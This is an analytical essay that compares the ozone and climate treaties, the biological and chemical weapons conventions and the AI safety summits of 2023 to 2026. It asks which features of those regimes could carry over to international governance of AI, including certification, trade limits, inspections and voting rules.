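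Whether the threat of exclusion works depends on where a country sells its AI and how badly its customers need it. Suppose a country earns 100 a year from AI and could earn another 10 by dropping its safety rules. If it earns 60 of the 100 in certified countries, it would lose 60 to gain 10. If it earns 95 at home and 5 in certified countries, it will drop the rules. Importers won't carry out the threat if banning the country's models would cost them 30 in lost productivity and they value the extra safety at 20. In aviation, a ban costs importers almost nothing, because travellers can take another airline. When only a few companies offer the most capable AI, a ban could be very expensive for the countries imposing it.

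The method therefore looks more effective against small exporters than against the United States and China, which have large home markets and develop most of the leading systems. Other countries can refuse even an important American product, as they did when they grounded the 737 MAX, but they acted after two crashes and had other aircraft to fly. Trager and colleagues recognise that the major powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation, and that the arrangement could collapse if a few key markets left.

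Software is also harder to stop at a border than an aircraft. A customs officer can't tell whether the engineer who designed a car part used an uncertified model, and anyone can copy a model whose developer has published it online. Controls would be more practical for chips, or for companies that openly sell access to their models and need payments from local customers. Trager and colleagues accept that export controls would need further development to handle software.

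A US rule of January 2025 came close to the export half of the plan. The Biden administration divided countries into groups, gave close allies nearly free access to advanced AI chips and limited how many most others could buy. But the groups depended mainly on a country's relations with the United States and the risk that chips would reach China, and hardly on how well its government supervised AI. In May 2025, before companies had to comply with the rule's main requirements, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw it. Any country that imports or exports enough to make certification matter could likewise use certification for its own ends, or abandon it after an election.

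United Nations University's *AI Governance Arbitrage* suggests certifying AI systems instead of countries. If a system met an accepted technical standard in one country, other countries would recognise its certificate, so developers would not have to repeat tests. Companies would have a commercial reason to take part, and a careful developer could keep its market even if its government was negligent. But the certificate would cover only the systems that developers submitted. A model that a company used internally, or trained and never offered for sale, would not need a certificate, even though it could cause harm.

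## The ozone and climate conferences

Governments set up almost the same institutions to protect the ozone layer and the climate. Each problem has a scientific panel, a framework treaty with few firm duties, and an annual conference that can add to the rules. The ozone conferences have nearly ended the use of the chemicals they set out to control, while greenhouse gas emissions remain close to their record high after 31 climate conferences. The shared structure can't explain this difference, which comes partly from how the ozone treaty changes its limits and treats countries outside it, and probably more from the chemicals themselves.

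### How the ozone rules tightened

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), common gases in refrigerators and spray cans, release chlorine high in the atmosphere, where it destroys ozone. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but European producers resisted controls.

When governments met in Vienna in March 1985, each side proposed controls that it could easily meet. A group that included the United States proposed a ban on CFC sprays, which its members had largely adopted already. The European Community proposed a cap on production capacity, which left its companies room to grow. The two sides agreed only on the Vienna Convention, which commits its members to do research and exchange data, and on a plan to negotiate limits by 1987.

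Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring (NASA, *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum*, 2026). In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, although nobody had yet proved that CFCs caused the hole. Industrial countries promised to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the century, and developing countries that used little of them got ten extra years.

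A 50% cut would not have stopped chlorine from building up. But in 1990 the parties agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000, and in 1992 industrial countries moved their deadline to the start of 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

The protocol's adjustment procedure made this easier. Once a chemical is on the protocol's list, the parties can tighten its limits at their annual meeting. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developing countries and the other countries voting. The new limit binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after formal notice, and no parliament has to ratify it. In practice the parties have decided by consensus, but a government that objects alone knows the others could outvote it.

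Adding a chemical to the list still requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In October 2016, the parties added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs in many products and turned out to be strong greenhouse gases. That amendment took effect in January 2019.

Expert panels told the parties how far they could cut ozone-depleting chemicals. One assesses the science roughly every four years, and its latest assessment reflects the work of hundreds of experts, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). Another assesses technology and costs. Many of its members have worked for companies that made or used the chemicals, and its committees review each use separately. For example, they could report that electronics companies had learned to clean circuit boards without CFCs, sometimes saving money, while makers of asthma inhalers needed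 more time. The parties then tightened the general limit and exempted the inhalers. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson gives these technology assessments much of the credit for the later cuts. Company experts have an obvious conflict of interest, but they came from competing firms and from customers as well as producers, so anyone who exaggerated by claiming that nothing could replace CFCs was likely to face someone who had already replaced them.

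### Trade limits, money and monitoring

A country that stayed outside the protocol could have attracted CFC factories from countries inside it. To prevent this, the parties banned trade in the listed chemicals with non-parties and restricted imports of products containing them, such as refrigerators. A non-party is exempt from the ban if it shows that it meets the protocol's limits. The trade rules seem to have been a major reason that South Korea, which exported cars and appliances, joined in 1992. As with flight bans, importing countries lost little by enforcing the rules, since they could buy refrigerators elsewhere.

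Poorer countries with large home markets had less to fear, and China and India refused to join until somebody paid for the change. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, through which industrial countries cover the extra cost of switching, such as converting a refrigerator factory. Seven developing and seven industrial countries run it. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if large countries such as China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Industrial countries have since paid in more than $4 billion.

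The Montreal Protocol has no inspectors, and governments report their own figures. But CFCs stay in the air for decades, and scientists can measure them there. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that annual emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes after 2012, although reported production was close to zero. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the increase to eastern China. China's government stepped up enforcement, and emissions soon fell back. Scientists were able to detect the emissions without the cameras and seals that the IAEA relies on, although detection took several years.

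Countries have phased out 99% of ozone-depleting substances, according to World Meteorological Organization figures reported in Infostart's *Fény az alagút végén* (2026). Measurements in Techno-Science's *Das Ozonloch wird größer* (2026) show that chlorine from these substances high above Antarctica has fallen by about a third from its peak. Scientists expect the ozone hole to recover in the 2070s.

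The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to progress. In 2025 the ozone loss peaked at 36.7 million tons, more than a quarter below the average for 1990–2010, according to WMO (2026). In 2026 the hole was the largest in a decade because unusually strong winds kept cold air over the pole. A scientist quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) said it might have been 1 to 2 million square miles (10–20%) larger if the atmosphere still contained as much of the ozone-depleting chemicals as in 2000.

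### How much of this the treaty caused

Paul Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year, and found that it would lose two-thirds of its ozone by 2065. This figure overstates the effect of the Montreal Protocol, because some governments would surely have acted on their own as the damage grew.

James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (1997) that governments already had their own reasons to cut CFC emissions before the Montreal Protocol required it. If each government weighs only its own benefits and costs, richer countries should cut more, because their citizens are willing to pay more for protection. Data on some 60 countries for the late 1980s fitted this model. Many had also cut emissions by more than the protocol required before its limits took effect. Murdoch and Sandler concluded that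 the protocol may have been more a symbol than a case of real cooperation.

US government estimates from the time support part of this. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) compares them with an economic model's estimates for the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate agreement.

| Policy | Benefit to the United States (billion dollars) | Cost to the United States (billion dollars) |
|---|---|---|
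| Montreal Protocol, all parties act | 3,575 | 21 |
| Montreal Protocol's cuts, United States acts alone | 1,373 | 21 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 12 | 325 |

On these numbers, the United States would have gained about 65 times what it spent on cutting CFCs even if it had acted alone, so it did not face a collaboration problem. The estimated benefits depend on counting skin cancers avoided over more than a century and on the value placed on each life, but they could be 50 times too high and still exceed the cost. The Kyoto row is less reliable because it reflects how little that agreement required, and because many economists have since raised their estimates of the damage from warming.

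Murdoch and Sandler's test has several weaknesses. Ulrich Wagner (2009) re-examined the evidence and questioned whether it supports the claim that the cuts were voluntary. The test also can't easily distinguish self-interest from compliance, because the protocol required more of rich countries than of poor ones, so compliance would have produced a similar pattern. Early cuts don't show that the treaty was irrelevant either, since a company that read the protocol in 1987 knew that its customers would soon need alternatives. The data end in the 1980s, before the full phase-out, the Fund and most of the cuts in developing countries.

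Sceptics also say that substitutes for CFCs were nearly available. Chemists did know where to look, but the 1987 treaty seems to have given companies the reason to finish developing them. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when US regulation stalled. In 1986 it said it could have some ready in about five years if there was a market. In March 1988, days after a scientific panel reported that ozone was declining over populated regions too, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Eugenie Dugoua (2021) found that patents and research on CFC substitutes rose sharply after 1987 compared with work on similar chemicals.

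The United States would probably have cut most of its CFC use without a treaty. South Korea, China and India, whose use was growing, were much less likely to have done so. The table also shows why it was in rich countries' own interest to pay them. Action by all other countries was worth about $2.2 trillion to the United States, while the Fund's first budget, from all donors together, was at most $240 million.

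### How the climate panel works

The UN's weather and environment bodies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own. Its volunteer scientists are divided into three working groups, which cover the physical climate, the effects of warming and ways of limiting emissions. Governments first approve an outline and nominate authors. The authors write successive drafts, which outside experts and then governments review. For its most recent report on the physical climate, published in 2021, 234 authors cited more than 14,000 papers and answered over 78,000 comments.

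At the end, government delegates go through the summary for policymakers line by line and must agree on every sentence. The authors are in the room and can reject wording that contradicts the full report. This makes the findings hard for any government to disown afterwards, which is a real advantage at a negotiation. The price is time, and sometimes content. In 2014 governments removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income from a summary, although the material stayed in the report underneath. (The authors of the International AI Safety Report, by contrast, keep control of its wording.)

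A full IPCC assessment cycle takes about seven years, and more than eight passed between the last two synthesis reports. The schedule is now in dispute. According to National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030*, uncertainty about when the next report will appear could leave governments without current evidence when they take stock of progress in 2028.

The ozone panels work faster than the IPCC because governments do not negotiate their text. The ozone technology panel can also recommend a date for ending a particular use of a chemical, while the IPCC may describe policies but not recommend them. But a faster IPCC would probably not have changed emissions much, because governments already had a clear enough account of the problem when they signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992.

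### Kyoto's targets and the Paris pledges

The climate convention holds a conference of its parties, or COP, every year. Its members have never agreed on a voting rule, so they have worked under draft rules of procedure since the 1990s and take major decisions by consensus. At COP31, in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, they discussed how they take decisions but did not reach agreement. The item moves automatically to the next agenda (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026, *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*).

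COP31 had 124,611 registered participants and adopted 46 decisions, according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*. It did not reach an overall agreement. The EU, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others objected to a final text that did not mention fossil fuels (Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026)). Accounts differ on who was to blame. Chatterjee and Kung, writing for an advocacy group, blame the EU for insisting on a reference to the transition away from fossil fuels. Sources in the Turkish presidency said that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference based on earlier decisions and that the EU then objected over trade, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. Saudi Arabia and Russia objected to a separate draft about cutting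 emissions, according to a think tank quoted in Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026). Under consensus, governments can block a text whether they want it to do more or less.

The Kyoto Protocol was the climate conference's attempt to copy the Montreal Protocol. Industrial countries accepted binding targets that averaged about 5% below their 1990 emissions for 2008–2012, and developing countries had none. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any such arrangement, and the United States never ratified the protocol. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall plus 30% in the next period, but it could avoid this penalty by refusing a new target. Canada, whose emissions were far above its limit, withdrew from the protocol.

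Kyoto nevertheless has an excellent compliance record. Igor Shishlov and colleagues (2016) found that all 36 countries that stayed in the treaty met their targets, nine of them only by using credits for cuts made elsewhere. But emissions in Russia and Eastern Europe had collapsed along with communist industry before anyone signed, and the 2008 financial crisis helped the other countries meet their targets. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr (2012) estimated that the targets themselves lowered emissions inside the committed countries by about 7%. They found no fall in the emissions caused by what those countries consumed, because imports from countries without targets rose. Kyoto had no equivalent of the ozone treaty's trade rules to prevent this. The EU's carbon charge on some imports now partly addresses the problem, and developing countries have attacked it at the COPs.

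The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced negotiated targets with pledges that each country writes for itself. Countries update their pledges every five years and report on progress, and the agreement's compliance committee cannot punish anyone. Nearly every country joined, though the United States has since left twice.

Global emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025, about the same as in 2024. They grew by 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), a summary of the UN Environment Programme's annual report on emissions. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others increased theirs by 7.2 billion (Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a reprint of the programme's own summary).

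| | Cut from 2025 level by 2030 | Cut from 2025 level by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Current pledges, if countries keep them in full | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Needed to peak at 1.7–1.8°C of warming and return to 1.5°C by 2100 | 18% | 45% |

The pledges would therefore deliver roughly a quarter to a third of the cut needed by 2035, leaving a shortfall of 16 billion tonnes a year. Warming would reach about 2.6°C by 2100 if countries kept their pledges and 2.8°C under current policies, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). The gap between pledges and policies seems to have narrowed, but mainly because the programme no longer counts the pledge that the United States abandoned. Compliance with an agreement can thus appear to improve when a member that was breaking it leaves.

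Climate scientist Rogelj (2026) points out that countries on course for their pledges usually set targets much weaker than what current trends would deliver anyway. Keeping such pledges is therefore little evidence of effort. China promised to cut emissions by 7–10% from their peak by 2035, and analysts quoted in Dawn note that it tends to set modest targets and exceed them.

The UN Environment Programme claims that the Paris Agreement played a key role in lowering projected warming and spurring renewable energy, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). This may be partly right, since growth in emissions did slow and a shared goal gave ministers and courts something to cite. But solar panels were already getting cheaper before 2015, thanks largely to German subsidies and Chinese factories, and nobody has convincingly separated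 the agreement's effect from that of cheaper panels. The latest round of pledges "barely moved the needle", according to the abstract of the *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025).

### What lets a conference tighten its rules

Montreal's voting rule would probably not fix the climate conference, because governments accept majority votes when they expect to be able to live with the results. Saudi Arabia would not agree to a vote on the future of oil, and if other countries held one anyway, it could leave, as Canada left Kyoto. Binding adjustments held in the ozone treaty partly because countries that left would lose trade.

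HFCs offer a rough test because governments have tried to limit these greenhouse gases under both the climate and ozone treaties. The Kyoto Protocol covered them together with carbon dioxide, and their use kept growing. Under the Montreal Protocol, they have their own timetable, a fund and trade limits, and China, India and the United States have all ratified. It is too early to judge the results. Emissions of fluorinated gases, which are mostly HFCs, still rose in 2025, and many developing countries did not have to freeze their use of HFCs until 2024. But governments that couldn't agree on carbon dioxide did agree to cut HFCs by 80% or more over the coming decades, which suggests that how narrow a problem is matters more than whether it belongs to climate policy.

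The most important condition is that the largest producers gain from acting even if others don't, as the United States did with CFCs. By contrast, a country that cuts carbon dioxide pays the whole cost and gets only its share of the benefit. The second condition is that the companies concerned can sell something else. DuPont could charge more for the substitutes than for CFCs, so it could profit from a faster phase-out, whereas a coal company has no such product. It also helps if experts can break the problem down by use and find the next affordable step, since each success makes the following limit easier to accept. Finally, somebody has to compensate the countries that would lose, which was cheap for refrigerators and would cost far more for entire energy systems.

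AI has some of the features that helped with ozone. A few companies make the leading models, and some safety rules would benefit a country even if it acted alone. For example, a government that makes its developers fix a model that helps criminals hack hospitals protects its own hospitals first. If the safer model does the same work at a similar price, it is comparable to the substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, and a conference could plausibly tighten such rules every year. The conference's founding text would need to let members update test methods and thresholds by vote, as the parties to the ozone treaty do with their limits.

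A pause on training more capable models looks more like the climate problem than the ozone problem. It is a collaboration problem, and the companies that paused would have no equivalent product to sell instead.

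## Biological and chemical weapons: one treaty without inspectors and one with them

Nearly every country has joined two treaties that each ban a whole class of weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it on a huge scale for almost two decades. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has an inspectorate, which verified the destruction of every stockpile that governments declared. Some of the difference must come from the weapons themselves, because germs are much harder to inspect than tonnes of nerve agent. Inspection also has limits, since the chemical inspectors could not prevent attacks in Syria.

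### The Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention bans its 189 members from developing, producing, acquiring or keeping biological weapons. Members hold a review conference roughly every five years. A government that suspects another of cheating can consult that government or ask the UN Security Council to investigate. Only Russia has made such a request to the Council, over its 2022 claims about laboratories in Ukraine, and only China voted with it. A support unit with four staff runs the meetings and collects declarations, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025).

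The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention and expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. In April 1979, anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and nobody had the right to check. Western governments grasped the size of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. American and British experts then visited some of the civilian sites, but Russia never let them into its main military laboratories.

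Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the convention's meetings since 2006, gives it a major part of the credit for biological weapons not spreading as widely as many people feared (CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026)). He may be right, but most members would probably have gone without these weapons anyway. The United States had given up its own in 1969, before the convention existed, and most other members had never had any. The Soviet Union cheated rather than close a large programme that its military valued.

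### Why the 2001 protocol failed

In 1995 the members began negotiating a protocol to add inspections. A draft by the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997) would have required each state to send a declaration to a new organisation, perhaps within 60 days of the protocol taking effect. By 2001 the chairman's text was about 200 pages long and combined declarations with visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations.

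The US ambassador, Donald Mahley, rejected the text on 25 July 2001. He argued that it would not catch cheats, would expose the secrets of companies and US biodefence laboratories, and could weaken export controls. The group worked by consensus, so the talks stopped.

The argument about catching cheats has some merit. Suppose a country has 2,000 laboratories and fermentation plants, two of which secretly work on weapons. If inspectors recognise a weapons site 80% of the time and wrongly suspect an innocent one 5% of the time, visiting every site would lead them to suspect about 100 innocent sites and one or two guilty ones. But the protocol's supporters, who did not expect visits to expose every violation, hoped visits would make secret work slower and riskier, as inspections seem to have done for nuclear weapons.

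The worry about secrets concerned the government's own work as well as that of drug companies. In September 2001 The New York Times reported that US agencies had secretly built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and, separately, a small germ factory made from parts that anyone could buy. Officials regarded both projects as legal research into threats, but explaining them to a foreign inspector would have been awkward.

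### Voluntary declarations and the current talks

Since 1987 members have been expected to send one another a yearly declaration covering, for example, their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks of disease. They disagree about whether this is compulsory, and no more than half did it in any year before 2021, according to *BWC confidence building measures*. The number reached 106 in 2023 and 113 in 2024 (CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025)), or about 60% of members.

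Even a full set of declarations would reveal little about compliance, because they don't contain enough detail to judge it and nobody has the job of compiling and comparing them. The Soviet Union filed declarations from the first year but left out its weapons programme.

In 2022 the review conference agreed to put verification back on the agenda for the first time since 2001, and set up a working group that may recommend legally binding measures. Members wanted the group to finish by the end of 2025. At their annual meeting that December, they could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure, and the meeting closed on the first of its three planned days (BWC Meeting of States Parties, *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties*, 2025).

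By the end of August 2026, delegates had formally or informally agreed on 93.5% of the text of the working group's report. That figure overstates their progress, since no part of the text counts unless everyone accepts the whole, and they had left some of the hardest questions until last. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), exporting countries want to keep the right to refuse sales that could contribute to weapons, while others want easier access to materials and technology. CBW Events reports that Iran and Russia had objected to the draft in recent sessions, and that the United States questioned references to "legally binding" verification. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding".

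The group's last five working days are due to start on 7 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. If the group succeeded completely, the convention would gain a scientific advisory body, a body to organise technical cooperation and another working group to discuss verification, but it would still have no inspectors. The US government has separately proposed using AI to help verify the convention, but many aspects of the idea were unresolved when officials presented it in Geneva in December 2025, according to CBW Events.

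### How chemical inspections work

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. It created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which is based in The Hague and has about 500 staff. Governments modelled the OPCW on the IAEA, as Wasil and colleagues note, but gave it authority over private industry in every member state, including the major powers.

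Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. This definition covers even poisons that nobody has invented yet. Inspectors also work from three lists of chemicals. The first includes sarin and other agents with almost no peaceful use, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of these in total. The third includes phosgene, which armies used in the First World War and manufacturers now use to make plastics. A government must declare any site that produces more than 30 tonnes of a chemical on this third list in a year, and inspectors may visit a site that produces more than 200 tonnes.

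The OPCW gives an ordinary chemical plant a few days' notice of a routine inspection. The inspectors compare the plant's records and equipment with the declaration, and may take samples to check for banned chemicals. To protect trade secrets, they can set their analysis software to identify only chemicals relevant to the convention. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, they carried out about 240 industrial inspections a year, and about 5,000 sites were open to them. That averages about one visit per site every 20 years, although inspectors go more often to plants that handle the more dangerous chemicals.

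Routine inspections cover only what governments declare. For hidden sites, the convention provides challenge inspections, in which any member can demand that inspectors visit any place in another member's territory. The accused government has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The accused government can still cover up equipment unrelated to the accusation, and it can keep inspectors outside the site's perimeter for more than four days after they reach the country.

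No government has ever asked for a challenge inspection. A request could reveal what the accuser's spies know, and if inspectors found nothing, the accused would appear innocent. A government might also fear a retaliatory demand to see its own military sites. The threat of inspection may have deterred some violations, but after almost 30 years without one, it probably does little to deter a determined cheat.

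### Why the chemical industry helped

Chemical companies accepted these intrusions partly because they had helped design them. Industry associations from the United States, Europe and Japan advised negotiators throughout the 1980s, and companies let governments hold trial inspections in their plants. The trials showed which records inspectors needed, and the negotiators wrote detailed rules on confidentiality.

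The companies also wanted to repair their reputation after Western firms supplied the Iraqi and Libyan weapons programmes. The convention restricted trade in listed chemicals with countries that stayed out, and when the US Senate debated ratification in 1997, the main American industry association warned that staying out could cost its members up to $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26.

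American drug companies, by contrast, opposed routine visits under the biological protocol. A chemical company can often hide a valuable process while an inspector checks for nerve agent, but a drug company's most valuable secret may be the microbe itself. The industry also had less to gain from visits, since few people associated it with weapons.

### The destruction of the stockpiles

Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and Russia and the United States held more than 90% of this. Inspectors checked the declared quantities and monitored the destruction. The United States destroyed its last declared munition, a rocket filled with sarin, in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, which completed the destruction of all declared stockpiles worldwide. The original deadline was 2007.

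The two largest stockpiles would probably have shrunk a good deal without the convention. In 1985 Congress ordered the army to destroy most of the American weapons, and in 1990 the two superpowers agreed to destroy most of what they had. Russia also needed foreign money to build its destruction plants. But inspection gave each side evidence that the other was destroying its weapons, and the convention required both countries to destroy their whole stockpiles.

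India is better evidence that the convention changed behaviour. In 1992 India promised Pakistan never to develop or acquire chemical weapons. After joining the convention, it declared about 1,000 tonnes of them, and it had destroyed them all by 2009. India might have destroyed them quietly without the convention, but it is hard to see why it would have admitted to having them.

### Syria and the poisonings attributed to Russia

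In August 2013 an attack with sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, and President Bashar al-Assad's government joined the convention the following month under a deal between the United States and Russia. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and ships took the most dangerous of them out of the country by June 2014. Their removal probably prevented worse attacks, though the threat of force did at least as much as the convention to bring it about.

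Syria had not declared its whole chemical weapons programme. Its forces dropped chlorine on several towns, and in April 2017 they used sarin at Khan Shaykhun, where about 90 people died. Chlorine was especially hard to control because it has many civilian uses and was not among the chemicals Syria had to give up.

At first, OPCW investigators were authorized only to establish whether chemical weapons had been used. A joint OPCW-UN body could also name those responsible, and it blamed Syrian forces for several attacks, including the one on Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed its renewal in late 2017. In June 2018 the convention's members voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW itself attribute attacks in Syria. Russia opposed this too but had no veto. The proposal would have failed under the biological convention's consensus rule.

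In April 2020 the new team first named the Syrian air force as responsible for chemical attacks. A year later, members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the OPCW, which did Assad little harm. The team's findings gave other governments grounds for sanctions and preserved evidence for trials, but they came too late to explain why large chemical attacks stopped after April 2018. American, British and French missile strikes that month and Assad's gains on the battlefield are more likely reasons.

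The OPCW gained real access only after Assad fell in December 2024. It said it might need to check more than 100 sites, although his government had declared only 27. In October 2026 the British government welcomed the restoration of Syria's rights and the destruction of 42 munitions in August (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*).

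In the same statement, Britain accuses Russia of using Novichok, a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union, against the former spy Sergei Skripal in Britain in 2018 and the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. Poison in a discarded bottle from the 2018 attack later killed Dawn Sturgess. Britain also says Russia "highly likely" poisoned Navalny with a different toxin in 2024 and systematically uses riot control agents and other toxic chemicals in Ukraine. Russia denies the poisonings.

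In 2017 the OPCW certified that Russia had destroyed its whole declared stockpile. After the Skripal attack its laboratories confirmed which poison the attackers had used, but the accusation against Russia rested on British police and intelligence work. More than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats. The convention's members added Novichok agents to the first list of chemicals in 2019, and in 2023 they voted Russia off the Executive Council for the first time. Britain's accusations about 2020, 2024 and Ukraine suggest that these penalties were too small to change Russia's behaviour.

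### The institution or the weapon

The Russian cases help to separate the two explanations because they involved the same institution that had overseen the stockpiles. Inspectors can count artillery shells and measure tanks of nerve agent, but an assassin needs only a few grams, which a small laboratory can make. The chemical convention has performed little better than the biological one against such small quantities.

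Pathogens are even harder to account for, because they grow. A single bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram. If it divides every half hour and has enough nutrients, it can become about 280 grams of bacteria in a day. A country could destroy all but one vial of its stock and rebuild it within weeks, so counting material as nuclear inspectors do would achieve little. Much of the equipment for growing pathogens is also used to make vaccines.

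Iraq shows that inspectors with strong powers can find a biological programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors could search anywhere in the country, and they discovered that it had imported tens of tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. They could count these supplies even though the germs themselves were almost impossible to count. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin for an offensive programme. It denied putting them into weapons until the following month, when Hussein Kamel, who had overseen its weapons programmes, defected. But uncovering the programme took four years of intrusive inspections in a defeated country under severe sanctions, and no government would accept such terms voluntarily.

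The type of weapon probably explains more of the difference between the two treaties' records than the institutions do, partly because it also affects which institutions governments will accept. But inspectors could have made the Soviet biological programme riskier to run. The decision rules also had an effect, since consensus let one government stop the biological protocol, while member states were able to give the OPCW the power to attribute attacks by holding a vote.

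A trained AI model resembles a pathogen because anyone who obtains the file can copy it, while advanced chips and large data centres are more like chemical plants, which inspectors can locate and count. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes restricting computing power for this reason, and suggests that experts regularly revise the limit as training becomes more efficient.

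## The AI summits, 2023 to 2026

The AI summits have no inspectors, permanent staff or voting rules, but they have produced a regular scientific report, helped to launch the government institutes that test AI models, and pushed several companies to write down how they would handle a dangerous model. Most of these company policies are vague, and the leading developers have since weakened their promise to stop work on a model they couldn't make safe, the promise that could have hurt them most.

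### Bletchley Park and Seoul

The British government held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that the most advanced models could do catastrophic harm and that governments should work together on the risks. The declaration contained no rules. Separately, companies promised some of these governments, but not China's, deeper access to new models before release. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that eight of these companies also signed commitments in Seoul the following year.

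Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes that week. The British one grew out of a taskforce set up several months earlier, so it might well have existed without the summit. But a host government wants something to announce, and the summit gave both countries a date to work towards.

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024. Ten countries and the EU agreed to link their institutes in a network. A wider group signed a ministers' statement, agreeing among other things to work on defining when a model's risks become severe. *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements* puts this group at 27 countries and the EU. China attended but did not sign the statement.

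Sixteen companies made more specific promises in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each agreed to set thresholds beyond which the risk from a model would be intolerable, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit. Each also agreed not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. The signatories came from the United States, Europe, the Middle East, South Korea and China. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* describes the fact that American and Chinese firms accepted the same commitments as particularly significant. Four more companies signed later.

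Publishing a framework is easy for a company, and companies gain from describing risks in similar terms. Stopping work on a model, however, is a collaboration problem. The commitments also let each company choose its own thresholds. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said governments would have to back it with formal regulation, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

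### Paris and New Delhi

France and India co-chaired the third summit in Paris in February 2025. They called it the AI Action Summit and gave much more attention to investment, jobs and the environment. China, India and the EU signed its declaration, which called for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) reported that 58 countries signed in all. According to Agence Europe's *AI Summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*, the signatories also wanted a global dialogue on governance and less concentration in the AI market.

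The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration, for nearly opposite reasons. US Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry. The British government thought the declaration was too vague about how global governance would work in practice and did not deal properly with national security. A stricter text might have won over Britain but would have been even less acceptable to the United States.

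The most tangible result of the Paris summit is probably Current AI, a foundation that started with $400 million to fund AI for public purposes. It was still making agreements a year later, including one with the Japanese developer Sakana AI that Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) welcomed in April.

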